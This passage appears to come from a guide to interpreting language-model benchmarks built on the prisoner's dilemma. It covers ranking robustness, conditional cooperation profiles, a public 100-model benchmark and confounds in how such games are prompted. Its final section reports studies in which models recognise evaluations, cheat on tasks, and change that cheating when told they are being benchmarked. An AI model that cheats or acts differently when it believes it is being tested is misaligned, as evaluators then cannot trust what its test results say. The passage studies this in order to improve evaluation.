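The best test is to rerun the whole tournament several times. In reruns of Axelrod's second tournament, tit for tat won only about 63 percent of the time. If new matches cost too much, the reader can draw a random sample of the logged matches, the same size as the log and with repeats allowed, recompute the ranking, and do this a thousand times. The share of these rankings that a model leads is a rough estimate of how secure its first place is.

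Suppose one model won 55 percent of its 200 matches and another won 50 percent of its 200. If we resampled the matches, the second model would finish ahead about one time in six. With 800 matches each, that would happen only about 2 percent of the time. These figures assume that the matches are independent. Models set to give nearly the same answer every time can produce a hundred almost identical matches, which contain little more information than one.

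A harsher test is to find how few results need to be deleted to change the leader. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated how much each comparison affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential comparisons and refitted the Bradley–Terry ratings. On Chatbot Arena, deleting 0.003 percent of the votes changed the top model. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) also found that changing fewer than 1 percent of the comparisons substantially affected the rankings in seven datasets.

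These are worst cases, since random data loss would rarely remove exactly the votes that matter. Both papers also study judgments of answers rather than games. But the method of Huang and colleagues identifies the comparisons that decide the order, and in a game benchmark the reader can then inspect those matches. If first place depends on a few forfeits or garbled moves, the table isn't enough to decide which model is better.

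### Report disposition separately from rank

A cooperation rate is a poor summary of disposition because retaliation and unprovoked defection lower it equally. A conditional cooperation profile separates them by giving the chance that a player cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

To compute one, the reader goes through a match round by round and records each outcome and what the player did next. In the example below, two invented agents, A and B, each play 11 rounds against an opponent that follows a fixed script. C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

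| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| Agent A | C | C | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C |
| Agent B | C | D | C | C | D | D | C | C | C | C | C |

A and its opponent both cooperated in rounds 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10, and A cooperated in the next round every time. The opponent exploited A in rounds 3 and 6, and A defected in the round after each. Checking what A did after the other outcomes, and doing the same for B, gives the two profiles.

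| Previous round | A cooperated next | B cooperated next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Agent cooperated, opponent defected | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Agent defected, opponent cooperated | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Both defected | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

Each agent cooperated in eight of the 11 rounds, and with Axelrod's payoffs each match ended 29–29, so no ranking of these two matches could separate the agents. But A plays tit for tat, while B twice defected unprovoked after mutual cooperation and never retaliated when exploited. Their scores match only because the opponent ignored what they did. If the opponent had retaliated against B's unprovoked defections, B would have scored lower.

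The published profile should include the counts, since "100 percent" can mean one case out of one. Blank rows are a bigger problem. Two models that cooperate throughout a match provide evidence for only the first row, so always cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger would all look the same. One solution is to use opponents that defect at random. In *Nicer than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025) tested three older models for 100 rounds against random opponents that defected at different rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave opponents that defected less than 30 percent of the time, while Llama 3 was exploitative unless the opponent always cooperated.

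Pal and colleagues instead described each outcome to the models and asked for the next move, 50 times per outcome. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated under the neutral prompt.

| Model | First round | Both cooperated | Model exploited | Model exploited the other | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
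| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

Claude and GPT-4o would cooperate with each other indefinitely and earn the same score, but after one accidental defection, only Claude would try to restore cooperation.

A profile based on one previous round can still miss the effect of earlier rounds. When the researchers described two previous rounds, Claude defected even after mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. Published profiles can be even coarser. *CoopEval* (2026) reports how models respond to the other player's last move, which doesn't distinguish a player that was just exploited from one that just defected along with the other player.

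Groups need a different measure because each player faces several opponents at once. Willis and colleagues plotted each strategy on two axes, one roughly tracking how often it cooperates and the other showing how it responds to others' cooperation. In four-player public goods games, Gemini's "collective" strategies were closest to a strategy that cooperates only if all three other players have just cooperated. Claude's and GPT's were closer to one that requires only one other cooperator. Although all of these strategies were labelled "collective", Gemini's would stop contributing much sooner.

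At this step, the reader should worry if the top-ranked model often defects after mutual cooperation, or if a report calls a model cooperative without evidence of how it responds when another player exploits it.

### A public case: 100 models and 10,000 games

*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a round-robin benchmark of more than 100 language models and about 10,000 games. In each game, two models talk, then each decides whether to give evidence against the other (defect) or withhold it (cooperate). The benchmark's ratings, statistics and transcripts are public. The post's main findings are that smaller models defect more than larger ones in the same series, and that the correlation between defection rate and win rate is below 0.5.

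The prompt describes prison sentences, which a player would want to keep short, but the rating depends on wins. A model wins only by defecting while its opponent cooperates, so it can't win more often than it defects. Some of the correlation between defection and winning therefore comes from the definition of a win.

Even so, a correlation below 0.5 means that differences in defection account for less than a quarter of the variation in win rates. One likely reason is that two defectors draw. Llama 3.1 8B defected almost every time and won more than 60 percent of its games, so its opponents must have cooperated in more than 60 percent of them. It would rarely have won against models that defected as often as it did. GLM-4.5 cooperated more than 60 percent of the time, so it won fewer than 40 percent of its games, but it finished in the top 15 because it often drew by persuading opponents to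 cooperate too.

The public transcripts should make it possible to rescore the benchmark by sentence length, which could change the ranking considerably. The payoffs need checking first, because the author says that two defectors both receive the longest possible sentence. In a prisoner's dilemma, the longest sentence goes to a cooperator whose partner defects. If the author's description is exact, a player gains nothing by defecting against a defector, and the game is closer to chicken.

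Chance also affects the ranking. One hundred models form 4,950 pairs, so 10,000 games allow about two per pair and 200 per model. A model that wins half its games would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is too wide to separate neighbors in a table of 100. Two games provide almost no evidence about how a particular pair interacts. The field also contains several sizes of the same model, so it would be sensible to test whether the ranking changes when one series at a time is removed.

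The defection rate is the only measure of disposition that the post discusses. The post calls the games repeated, but if each game comes down to one decision, there is no previous round from which to compute a profile. The transcripts can also be used to measure how often a model promises to withhold evidence and then gives it, which Llama 3.1 8B apparently did a lot.

The data can show which of these models, most of them now old, defected more under one prompt, and that defecting more did not reliably bring a higher rank. They can't show that defection leads to better payoffs, because the ratings leave out the prison sentences. They also can't show that small models are more aggressive, because small models are also more likely to misunderstand the game.

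### Other explanations for the same moves

#### Lack of skill

A model may defect because it has misread the payoffs or lost track of the match. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) left out smaller models partly because they couldn't follow the rules or the required format. If a benchmark's software replaces an unreadable answer with a default move, it may record that failure as cooperation or defection.

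Before interpreting each model's play, Fontana and colleagues tested whether it understood the rules and could read the record of past rounds. A reader can ask the models similar questions, such as what a player earns for defecting against a cooperator, or what the opponent did in round 4. A reader can also change the payoffs so that cooperating earns more whatever the opponent does. A model that still defects is probably confused. When models write strategies for others to turn into programs, using the same converter for every model keeps differences in coding skill from affecting the comparison.

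#### The wording of the prompt

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) gives two prompts for the same ten-round game with the same payoffs. One offers the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". The other asks the model to choose whether to cooperate fairly or "exploit the other person for personal gain". A model that avoids the second option may be responding to the word "exploit" rather than to the game.

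Smaller changes, such as prompt wording, also matter. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) examined prompts that suggest a choice in advance in two social dilemmas. How much models followed the suggestion depended more on its wording than on which model was used. Models followed it more when it read like an instruction than when it read like permission.

A reader who can run new matches could copy the design in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026). It keeps the payoffs fixed and varies how the prompt presents the model's persona, the game's instructions and the record of past rounds. Each version gets 30 runs, against four fixed opponents and a copy of the model. If the models' ranking changes with the wording, the benchmark has measured a response to a prompt, and no single ranking of their dispositions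 is justified.

#### Familiarity with famous games

The prisoner's dilemma and praise for tit for tat appear in many books and articles, so a model may repeat what it has read instead of working from the payoffs. To make this less likely, *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) called the moves GREEN and BROWN. A model could still recognize the game from its famous payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but the study used 10, 7, 0 and 0 instead. With those numbers, a player facing a defector gets 0 whether it cooperates or defects, so it isn't quite the same game. A better test keeps the order of the payoffs and changes the labels, the story and the numbers. If a model reciprocates only in the famous version, it may not do so in other settings, such as a negotiation over delivery dates.

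#### Recognizing a test

A matrix game looks like a test, and current models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of episodes in one set of tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

A model can notice a test and still behave as usual. A LessWrong post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes evaluation awareness (recognizing a test) from evaluation invariance (behaving the same way regardless). It cites an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. In 43 percent of transcripts, Anthropic linked such signs to a particular choice the model made. This figure isn't directly comparable with the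 percentage from AISI's tests, which used different situations and methods, and it doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse.

The direct way to check whether a model's behavior depends on what it is told about a test is to change only that part of the prompt. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

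Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, got a different result using OpenAI's safety tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved its success rate in opposite directions. The two results may be compatible, because peralice's added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test does not always make models look better.

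For a game benchmark, this suggests running the same matches with three prompts: one that gives no purpose, one that describes a test of strategy, and one that describes a test of cooperation. If a model's profile changes between them, its rank partly reflects its guess about what the designer wanted. Searching the transcripts for remarks about being tested is not enough, because a model could suspect a test without writing that down. AISI found that models can now solve much harder problems without writing out their reasoning.
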